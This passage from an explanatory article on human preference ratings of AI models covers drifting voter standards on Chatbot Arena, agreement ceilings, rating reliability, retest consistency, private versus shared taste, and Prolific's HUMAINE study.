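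That comparison may not follow individual people, because Arena's log identifies a voter by a scrambled code derived from a network address. Everyone in an office or university may share one address, and a person who votes at home and on a phone may have two. If students trying out the models for fun were replaced by programmers using them for work on the same network, "the same voter" would become harsher even though no one's standard had changed. The strictest test, of one voter on one pair, also rests on only 1,292 of these codes.

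The other serious doubt is that questions could have become harder in ways the log doesn't show, since it contains labels for the prompts but not their text. Chen and colleagues calculated that these unmeasured features would have to be tied to the trend 36 times as strongly as the measured ones to explain it away, if prompts could account for at most 2.6 per cent of the variation in votes on a pair. If prompts could account for 10 per cent, the figure falls to 2.7 times. Prompts that recur often on the site would be a better check. The rise on those was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the uncertainty range includes zero.

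The tests make it hard to attribute the whole rise to the models or the website, so a change in the voters is the most likely explanation. It is much less clear why the voters changed. The votes are not enough to tell whether people raised their standards or read more closely. They are also not enough to show that better AI raised people's standards, because the average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, and many other things may have done the same. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question, in which people use stronger or weaker AI for a while and then all rate the same saved answers.

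### Judging by what one is used to

Their preferred explanation comes from adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in full in 1964. According to the theory, people judge a thing by how far it lies above or below an internal reference point, called the adaptation level. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes this level as the average of the stimuli in the context. As people see better answers, the average rises, and an answer that used to be above it may now fall below it.

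*Nudge and bias in subjective ratings* shows how strong such effects can be. One group first rated only very appealing computer icons, and another rated only very unappealing ones. The two groups gave similar ratings because each spread its marks over the whole scale. When the first group then rated unappealing icons, it gave them lower marks than it otherwise would have.

On Arena, Chen and colleagues found that meeting a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next. They take this as a sign that a voter's standard reflects long experience, so one more battle hardly changes it. That is reasonable, but the lack of a short-term effect is weak evidence that voters become harsher gradually.

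In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people coloured dots and gradually made the blue ones rarer. The participants began to call purple dots blue. Arena voters may likewise have begun to call mediocre answers bad as truly bad ones became rare.

### The speech system that seemed to get worse

Researchers on synthetic speech met this problem long before chatbots. They usually ask listeners to rate recordings one at a time, typically from 1 to 5, and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) retested systems from a 2013 speech competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

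Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied the effect more systematically. They started with ratings of 187 systems from one large test, then ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the original test, nobody had given any of the top eleven a 1. When listeners heard only those eleven, they gave many 1s, even though five of the eleven were recordings of real human speech. One system's score fell by 1.28 points, though its first score may have been partly luck, since the researchers had picked the eleven for their high scores.

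Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, as high ratings were still more common than low ones. They also became better at telling good systems apart. Among the top eleven systems, 2 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest test.

Published scores for Tacotron 2, a 2018 speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that the scores are not comparable because the three tests used different listeners, sentences and set-ups, but they suspect that the scores fell partly because the system was tested alongside better ones. Anyone who plotted the scores would wrongly conclude that the system had got worse. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) therefore tells researchers never to compare their score with one from another paper, and to include the rival system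 in their own listening test.

### Why Arena's own figures fell

Arena has published figures that seem to contradict the rise in "both are bad" votes. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena's head of AI capability, Gostev (2026), gave the share of these votes in battles between the top 25 models. It was 17 to 20 per cent before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fell to about 12 per cent after OpenAI's o1 and to about 9 per cent by early 2026.

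The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues held the models fixed, while Gostev's top 25 changed as better models came out. In the threshold model, rejections fall when the quality of the better answer rises faster than r, even if r is rising too. The periods also differ, since the log Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024 and most of the decline Gostev found came after that.

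Arena's *March 2026* (2026) called the series "a real-world view of how the frontier has shifted". If voters' standards kept rising, the series understates the shift, because some answers rejected in 2026 would have satisfied voters in 2023. Nobody has measured by how much. Extending the earlier trend of 1.71 points a month over the eighteen months to February 2026 would add 31 points, more than the whole share of rejections. The drift must therefore have slowed, or had less effect on answers that were well above voters' standards.

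Other changes also affect the series. Gostev said people now ask much harder questions, which would also hide improvement. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* confirms that the share of hard prompts and coding prompts had grown by mid-2025. In May 2025 the site also introduced a new interface that gives both models drawn for the next round the winning answer as a starting point. About 30 per cent of votes in the new interface came from these later rounds, which may produce more or fewer rejections than fresh prompts.

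The fall in rejections from about 18 per cent to 9 is still good evidence that the best models satisfy Arena's visitors more often. On software questions from experts, rejections fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Models improved less in creative writing than in mathematics, and only modestly in medicine, finance and law.

### Using old models as a yardstick

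If standards drift in the same way for all models, researchers can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 per cent of a model's battles in March and 21 per cent in July. If rejections for other pairs of frozen models rose by 5 points over the same months, only 1 point of the 6-point increase is specific to that model.

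Chen and colleagues tested a drift correction on the eighteen frozen models with the most votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift only from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on pairs that did. Before the correction, "both are bad" verdicts rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and seventeen of the eighteen models would have seemed to be getting worse if tracked individually. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

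The correction removes any shift that the models share, so it would work equally well if prompts had become harder for every model. Its success is therefore not evidence that voters became pickier. The correction also does more than Arena's practice of holding one old model's score constant, which still allows the meaning of "both are bad" to change.

To use the method, a site has to keep running old models and showing them to voters. Even then, the old models answer new prompts each month. A stricter check would be to have new voters periodically judge the same saved prompts and answers, which would also hold the task fixed. Even this may not keep the standard constant. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, earlier researchers found that speech scores changed with the other recordings in a test even when every listener heard the same reference samples.

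Chen and colleagues also suggest asking separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. They don't think a site should always remove the drift. If people now need more from an assistant, their lower satisfaction is real, and a company deciding what to build next should know about it. But drift is a problem for a developer who trains a model on several years of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels, because an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed a year later.

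## How far do raters agree, and what limit does that set?

Two people who judge the same pair of answers often choose differently. They may have different tastes, or one of them may be undecided and would choose differently if asked again. Both kinds of disagreement make votes harder to predict, and a single round of voting isn't enough to distinguish them. Arena usually has only one vote per pair of answers, so most of the evidence about agreement comes from smaller studies in which several people judge the same outputs, or one person judges them twice.

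### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists figures from earlier work: 73 to 77 per cent for text summaries, 63 per cent for the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers, and 60 per cent for music.

Such percentages are hard to compare because people who guess also agree sometimes. Two people tossing coins agree half the time, and two people picking at random from four options agree a quarter of the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

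κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. With two equally popular options, 63 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of chatbots' social skills, three people each gave a comparison one of four labels. All three agreed on 39 per cent of the comparisons and all three differed on 8 per cent, so pairs of raters agreed about 57 per cent of the time on average. If chance agreement is one in four, kappa is about 0.42, which is higher than in the two-option example even though the raters agreed less often.

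Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of statistic as on the raters. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Two of them gave exactly the same score 58 per cent of the time. A version of kappa that penalises near misses less than larger gaps averaged 0.53, and one that counts every near miss as a disagreement was 0.35.

Absolute ratings add another source of disagreement because people use scales differently. When experts rated aesthetics from 1 to 5 for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10 per cent of the time and another 81 per cent. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared outputs in pairs.

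### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that a share p of all raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a program has to predict the next vote without knowing who will cast it. Its best strategy is to always name the more popular answer, which will be right with probability p, the share of raters who prefer that answer. This probability is the agreement ceiling for that pair of answers. If 78 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the ceiling is 78 per cent, but two raters agree only about 66 per cent of the time.

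Some pairs divide people more than others, so the average agreement does not give one exact ceiling. It gives a range:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Solving the first equation for p gives the upper limit, which applies when every pair splits people in the same proportion. The lower limit holds because 1 − p is never larger than p, so p² + (1 − p)² is at most p² + p(1 − p), which equals p.

Two extreme cases with 66 per cent agreement show why the range is wide. If every pair splits raters 78 to 22, the ceiling is 78 per cent. If raters are instead unanimous on 32 per cent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best predictor gets all the unanimous pairs right but only half of the others, so the ceiling is 66 per cent.

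Applied to the earlier figures, and treating each judgement as a choice between two options, the formula gives these ranges.

| What people judged | Two raters agree | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 60% | 60–72% |
| Chatbot answers | 63% | 63–75% |
| Summaries, lowest figure | 73% | 73–84% |
| Summaries, highest figure | 77% | 77–87% |

A reward model that predicts 70 per cent of votes on chatbot answers might therefore have room to improve, or it might already be as accurate as any predictor could be. Published ceilings often don't show this uncertainty. *TripScore* (2025), on travel plans, converts 71.7 per cent agreement on three labels into a ceiling of about 84 per cent. It assumes that raters are equally likely to err on every item, which puts the ceiling at the top of its possible range. If the disagreement is concentrated in a few contentious items, the ceiling could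 be as low as 72 per cent.

Collecting more votes per pair narrows the range, but with two options this takes at least four votes. If a rater picks the first option in a pair with probability p, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). The average two-rater agreement across pairs therefore determines the average three-rater agreement, so a third vote adds no information. In the example with 66 per cent agreement, four raters would be unanimous on about 38 per cent of pairs if every pair were equally divisive, and on about 41 per cent in the mixed case. Detecting that difference reliably would take a few thousand pairs.

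Using the majority's share in a small panel as p overstates the ceiling. Even if the population is evenly split, three raters always produce a majority of at least two to one, and the majority's share averages 75 per cent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) criticises earlier research on disagreement for ignoring the bias from having few labels per item.

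### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although developers often treat the agreement between two people as the most a model could achieve. When raters split 78 to 22, a second person agrees with a random rater only 66 per cent of the time, because the second person sometimes votes with the minority. A model that always picks the popular answer agrees 78 per cent of the time. It doesn't need better judgement than people to do this, only accurate predictions of what most of them like.

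Comparing a model with a panel's majority can make it look even better, because a majority is a steadier target than one person. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, an LLM judge matched the majority of the four raters on 68 per cent of the images, while two people agreed on 58 per cent. When the researchers compared the judge with each rater separately, its kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two people was 0.53, so the judge agreed with the raters about as well as a fifth rater would have.

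A fairer human benchmark is how often one rater matches the majority of the others. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured this at 74.1 per cent for graphic design and called it the "single-rater ceiling". Their trained model reached 61.1 per cent. A model could exceed this ceiling, despite its name, because a single designer is not the best possible predictor of the others.

A model can be called superhuman only if the task has right answers that people sometimes miss. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that such answers exist, even if nobody knows them. It proves that if many raters agree with each other on a fraction *a* of items, their average accuracy is at most about √*a*, provided that when one rater is right, the others are more likely to be right. For 66 per cent agreement the limit is 81 per cent, so a model with a proven accuracy above that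 would be better than the average rater. Pure matters of taste have no right answers, so a model can outdo a person only at predicting what people will choose.

### How many ratings make a reliable average?

Classical test theory treats each numerical rating as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average rating that the whole population of raters would give, so error includes a rater's unusual taste as well as carelessness. The reliability of one rating, ρ(1), is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores.

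Averaging k ratings leaves the variation in true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by k, if the errors are independent. The reliability of the average is then

ρ(k) = kρ(1) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ(1))

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive that suits it unusually well, in which about 80 trained raters scored each of 140 recordings of people speaking English in a role play. Most of the speakers were learners. For fluency, the reliability of a single rating was 0.371. With five raters, the formula gives

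ρ(5) = (5 × 0.371) / (1 + 4 × 0.371) = 0.75

Even a perfect predictor of the true scores would have a correlation of only √ρ(k) with the panel's average, because the average contains error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this limit and the expected correlation for one additional human rater, √(ρ(1) × ρ(k)).

| Raters on the panel | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation | One more rater's correlation |
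|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

In Uehara's data, individual raters' correlations with the consensus averaged 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60. The median was higher, at 0.73, so a minority of raters with very low correlations must have pulled the average down. An automated scorer that combined speech timing with an LLM's judgement reached 0.82, which was better than 81 per cent of the individual raters but well below the limit of 0.99.

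The gap between human agreement and the best score a model could reach is widest when raters are noisy. In one set of essays by English learners, Uto found that two raters agreed at an average of 0.50 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. An ideal model could reach about 0.82 against the average of the two raters. A published model had reached 0.69 on a somewhat different split of the essays, so it had passed human agreement but still had room to improve.

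Low reliability can also be used to excuse a weak model. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated that a single rating of how safe a street looks to pedestrians had a reliability of only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest correlation a model could reach was 0.74. The paper's model reached 0.26, so disagreement among the raters explains only part of its shortfall.

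Broukhim and colleagues measured how many raters are needed to score chatbot answers reliably. They had 94 people rate paired answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. One group read the answers and the other heard a synthetic voice speak them. A single rating had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, which is poor by the usual conventions. Three or four raters were enough for moderate reliability, and about nine raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio.

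Yet the two groups' averages favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Many of the comparisons were close, and the groups agreed more often when one answer was the clear winner. Even a reliable average may change when people listen instead of reading, because reliability means only that a similar panel would reproduce the result under the same conditions.

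### Asking the same person again

If 70 per cent of votes go to answer A and 30 per cent to answer B, it could mean that 70 per cent of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that every rater chooses A seven times out of ten. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats fixed preferences as a special case of a model in which each rater has their own probability of choosing an answer.

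In both cases, two different raters disagree 42 per cent of the time, so a single round of votes looks the same. The results differ when each rater judges the pair a second time. Raters with fixed preferences never contradict themselves, while torn raters contradict themselves 42 per cent of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general rule, which can be written in terms of q, a rater's own probability of choosing A:

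(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement with oneself) = 2 × (variance of q among raters)

If different people disagree on 34 per cent of votes and the same people contradict themselves on 24 per cent, lasting differences between people account for the remaining 10 points.

Few preference studies include a retest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

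The formula for the agreement ceiling also applies to one person's repeated choices. If people repeat their choices 68 per cent of the time, a program with perfect information about each person's leanings would be right between 68 and 80 per cent of the time. For strong preferences the range is 74 to 85 per cent, and the researchers' reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of them correctly. The model may therefore be close to the limit, but the retest is too small to tell. With 75 repeats, the 68 per cent figure is uncertain by at least 10 points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

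In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded preferences are not stable attitudes. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. These people seemed to answer despite having no opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100, one person saw the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and they classified 57 per cent of these as non-attitudes. The share can't be generalised to all preferences, because they had selected the cases for being inconsistent. Of a broader set of 683 pairs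 of very similar exchanges, 20 per cent had scores at least 15 points apart. These were also absolute ratings, which are sensitive to changes in a person's standards, so someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 another might still reliably prefer it to a rude one.

Inconsistency does not always cancel out in the average. In a second dataset, on how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Some of this may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, discarding "noisy" raters can change the result as well as its precision.

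Retesting can separate lasting differences between people from each person's inconsistency, but it cannot explain either. People who change their vote may have been careless, may like both answers equally, or may have changed their taste since the first session. People who repeat their vote may just remember it. A longer gap between sessions makes remembering less likely but gives tastes more time to change.

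Raters can be consistent without judging what the researcher wanted. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean kind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both would pass a retest, even though the question's wording causes their disagreement.

### What a majority label leaves out

Many datasets keep only the majority's verdict on each item, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. With few raters, the label may also differ from the majority view in the population. If 70 per cent of the population prefers answer A, most of a five-person panel will choose B about 16 per cent of the time. This rises to about 32 per cent if 60 per cent of the population prefers A.

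More raters per item would help, but on a fixed budget that means fewer items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, using datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjective labels. One simulated model's answers had the same spread as the human raters' answers, and another's had added noise. They varied the numbers of items and raters to see when a statistical test would detect that the first model was better. About 1,000 total ratings were enough on every dataset for at least one way of scoring the models, usually with more than ten raters per item.

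The best balance between more items and more raters per item depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

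For a simple win rate between two models, collecting one vote per prompt is usually most efficient. Suppose the models are equal overall, but each one's chance of winning varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts gives a typical error of 1.6 points, while ten votes on each of 100 prompts give 2.5 points, because the result depends more on which prompts the researcher happened to pick. Arena collects one vote per pair of answers, which is therefore sensible for ranking models but leaves the agreement ceiling unknown.

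Raters sometimes find more than one label reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Making each rater choose a single label then loses information, even with a large panel. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people consider a comment toxic, 30 consider it harmless, and 30 think either label is reasonable. The majority label depends on how those last 30 choose, even if nobody's opinion of the comment changes. If they divide evenly, the comment is labeled "toxic" by 55 votes to 45, but if they all choose "harmless", it is labeled "harmless" by 60 to 40.

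Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot show how many people found each label reasonable. This matters when a developer uses human labels to select an LLM judge, since people and models may choose differently when more than one label is reasonable. In experiments with eight models and eleven rating tasks, the judge that best matched people's forced choices sometimes performed worse, by up to 30 per cent, than the judge chosen by the researchers' own method. The size of that loss is uncertain because the datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to test different assumptions about how often people would have accepted a second label.

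They recommend adding an option such as "maybe" or "tie", with clear instructions on when to use it. If raters have already made forced choices, a researcher can ask people to give both a single choice and every label they find reasonable for a small sample of items. In the experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

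## How does one person's taste differ from the average?

When two people disagree about a poem because of lasting differences in taste, collecting more votes will not remove the disagreement. The larger these differences are, the less accurately an average rating predicts what any one person will like. Psychologists have measured these differences, mostly using pictures of faces, landscapes and paintings.

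### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose that several judges rate the same pictures twice, a week apart. Each rating is a sum of five parts:

rating = overall average + picture + judge + (judge × picture) + noise

The picture part of a rating is how much more or less people in general like this picture than other pictures, which is shared taste. The judge part is how generous the judge is with marks. The judge × picture part is how much more or less this judge likes this picture than its popularity and the judge's generosity would predict. Whatever repeats in the second session is private taste, and whatever changes between sessions is noise.

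With two sessions, a researcher can estimate the variance, V, that each part contributes, and then work out how much of people's lasting preferences is private:

private share = V(judge × picture) / [V(judge × picture) + V(picture)]

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) applied this method to faces. In the first experiment, 31 people rated 77 portraits from 1 to 7. Shared taste accounted for 34 per cent of the variance and private taste for 33 per cent, so private taste made up 49 per cent of the two combined. This private share was 56 per cent in an experiment with faces and judges from several ethnic groups, and 44 per cent in one with 100 students. These shares exclude differences in how generously judges rated overall, on the assumption that they reflect marking habits. Counting those differences as taste raises the private share to between 57 and 65 per cent. Some of the differences probably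 do reflect taste, since the students who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look at the faces for longer.

Average ratings of faces can be very reliable even when individual judges agree little. Hönekopp calculated that 80 judges whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.10 with one another produce an average with a reliability of 0.90. High reliability was therefore weak evidence for other researchers' conclusion that people largely share a taste in faces. Similarly, if a leaderboard has narrow margins of error, another large crowd would probably produce the same ranking, but the people in that crowd may still want quite different things.

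### It depends on what people are judging

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used the same method to compare faces with abstract paintings. They asked 95 women to rate 100 faces and 100 paintings, and told about half of the women to follow their own taste. The table shows that group's results next to those from Hönekopp's first experiment. The columns add up to slightly less than 100 per cent because they leave out small differences between sessions.

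| Part of the variance | Faces (Hönekopp) | Faces (Leder and colleagues) | Abstract art (Leder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34% | 45% | 16% |
| Private taste | 33% | 26% | 47% |
| Judge's generosity | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| Noise | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| Private share of lasting taste | 49% | 36% | 74% |

The other women rated each picture as they thought people in general would. For faces, their average ratings correlated 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste. For paintings the correlation was only 0.64, so people seem to have a much vaguer idea of what others like in abstract art.

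*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of picture. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) used that paper's published data to calculate the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for the interiors of buildings, 0.38 for their exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. People were about equally consistent with themselves for all five kinds, so carelessness does not explain the differences. The order was similar when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

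Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks because faces and landscapes matter in everyday life in much the same way for everyone. Bruder and colleagues tested a version of this idea on singing. They expected 62 listeners to agree most about lullabies, which are found in many cultures, and least about opera. The listeners agreed about equally on both, and least on pop. It is therefore risky to guess from general principles how much people's tastes in chatbot answers or web designs differ.

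The private share also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Hönekopp split the faces from each experiment into a half with middling average ratings and a half with high or low ones. Private taste made up 84 per cent of lasting taste for the middling faces and 35 per cent for the others. The variance of private taste was almost the same in both halves, at 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the others. The variance of shared taste was only 0.13 for the middling faces, compared with 1.26 for the others, because people had little to agree about when the faces were similarly attractive.

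The same should happen as AI models improve. Nearly everyone prefers a model that writes fluent stories to one that writes nonsense, but when both models write well, more of the votes depend on private taste, even if nobody's taste has changed.

These variances also give a rough idea of how much a program could gain by knowing whose vote it has to predict. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a prediction that has a correlation of ρ with a person's ratings picks the one they rate higher of two items with probability

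1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For the faces in Hönekopp's first experiment, knowing the average taste perfectly would give about 72 per cent accuracy, and knowing each judge's own taste perfectly would give about 85 per cent. For abstract art, the figures are 64 and 83 per cent, with noise accounting for the remaining error in both cases.

### The best average may be nobody's favourite

Suppose that three readers rate four poems out of ten.

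| Poem | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyming | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Free verse | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Comic | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Plain | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The plain poem has the highest average rating and beats each of the others by two votes to one. Yet it is nobody's favourite, and each reader rates their own favourite three points higher. If every reader would give the same ratings again, 94 per cent of the variation in the table is private taste.

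The writer Gwern Branwen argues that developers produce the plain poem when they train models on pooled ratings. Branwen compares the result to a suit made to fit everybody, which may not fit anybody. Branwen was replying to a proposal to improve AI prose with ratings from a broad range of people with good taste, such as professional editors. Branwen objects that changing the group of raters only produces a different average, and that only aiming at the individual reader would solve the problem.

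Branwen is right that a larger pool of raters doesn't solve the problem. More raters make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't change V(judge × picture).

How bad the compromise is depends on the private share and on how hard the developer selects for the average. Suppose a program predicts the average taste in abstract art perfectly, generates 10,000 pictures and keeps the one with the highest average. That picture will be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in shared taste. With the private share that Leder and colleagues found, average taste correlates at about 0.5 with any one person's lasting taste, so a typical viewer will place the picture about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Half of all viewers would prefer at least 260 or so of the rejected pictures. Branwen expects the mismatch to matter most under this kind of heavy selection. Pooling still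 helps, since a typical viewer would like the chosen picture better than 97 per cent of the others.

A chatbot can also adapt without knowing who is asking. Ana can request a rhyming poem, and the way people phrase their questions shows some of what they want. The compromise then mainly affects preferences people don't express.

Branwen also asked a developer of an image generator and a senior person at a language-model company how much of their ratings reflected individual taste. Neither knew. Two conversations prove little about the industry, but public datasets also lack this information. *PEARL* (2026) notes that Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless answers does not identify the raters. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists five large collections of preferences between AI images, none with more than about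 two ratings per image. Without repeated ratings and a record of who gave them, nobody can work out afterwards how much of the ratings reflects individual taste.

### What HUMAINE found about people

HUMAINE, a study of how the public experiences chatbots, has much more information about its raters than Arena. It belongs to Prolific, a company that sells access to study participants. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant picks a topic and writes at least three messages, which go to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picks the better model, or calls a tie, on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and finally names an overall winner.

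Prolific tried to predict the overall winner from the conversation, using features such as length, hedging and quality scores from an LLM judge, but accuracy peaked at about 66 per cent. An LLM judge that read both conversations side by side was barely more accurate, even with the participant's earlier explanations, and sorting people into hidden groups with different preferences did not help. The company also had a model explain some of the choices and turned its explanations into new features. These sounded convincing but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the model scored them without seeing who had won.

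People did tend to judge in the same way from one vote to the next. In about 42 per cent of decisive votes, the overall winner also won on nearly every quality and lost on none. In 41 per cent, it won on some qualities and tied on the rest, and in 17 per cent it lost on at least one. Prolific divides these patterns into finer types, and people who voted more than once repeated a type 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. A person's history also helped to predict whether they would call a tie, raising the prediction score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

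These habits may have little to do with taste in answers. Someone who always ticks the same model in all five rows repeats a pattern regardless of what the models wrote, much as a generous judge gives every face high marks. The company also found that win rates for frequently compared pairs of models differed by 25 to 40 points between patterns. But it derives the patterns from the votes themselves, so they cannot explain why people voted as they did.

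People's judgments had little to do with their demographics. Prolific states that age, country, education and ethnicity explain about 1 per cent of how people judge. The only 1 per cent figure it breaks down is for how much people wrote in optional comments, not which model they chose, but the link between demographics and judging patterns was also very weak. Research on faces has found something similar. *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, from Neuroscience News, describes a twin study in which even identical twins disagreed about who was attractive, mostly because of their individual experiences.

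Yet demographic groups do rank models differently. In an earlier round with 28 models, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many models were too close to separate. Groups can also rank models differently even when knowing someone's age barely helps to guess their vote. If 52 per cent of younger people and 48 per cent of older people prefer model A to model B, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders.

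### Can separate conversations measure agreement?

HUMAINE's participants each hold their own conversations. One asks about a knee injury and another about football, so no two people judge the same pair of answers. This makes the votes realistic, because the person who asked about the knee injury knows best whether the advice suited it. It also means the study cannot directly measure how often people agree.

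Prolific nevertheless concludes that people who pick a winner mostly agree on which answer is better. The votes support only a much weaker claim. If other people would react to a conversation as the person who had it did, a prediction accuracy of 66 per cent implies only that two people shown the same pair would agree between 55 and 100 per cent of the time. The 34 per cent of votes predicted wrongly could reflect private taste, noise or some quality of the answers that the features did not capture. The company accepts that it cannot yet tell lasting preferences from inconsistency, and plans to have the same people judge the same comparisons twice.

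Using a person's history did not improve the predictions, but this is also weak evidence against private taste. The study has only about two decisive votes per person, usually on different topics and different models, which is too few to reveal an individual's taste.

The company found that a single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in the five ratings people gave after each conversation. It sees this as support for the 66 per cent limit and thinks the match is probably no coincidence. But the two percentages measure different things. The limit is on accuracy, and a coin toss would be 50 per cent accurate while explaining none of the variance. With normally distributed scores, a prediction that explained 65 per cent of the variance would be right about 80 per cent of the time, and one that was right 66 per cent of the time would explain only about 23 per cent. The factor also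 describes how closely one person's five ratings go together. If each person gave five identical ratings, it would account for all the variance, but the votes might be no easier to predict from the conversation.

To measure agreement, Prolific could show saved conversations to several new people, and to the original participants again a few weeks later. The new people could not fully judge whether advice was useful to someone else, so this would work better for stories or general questions than for personal advice.

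### How much do a person's own ratings help?

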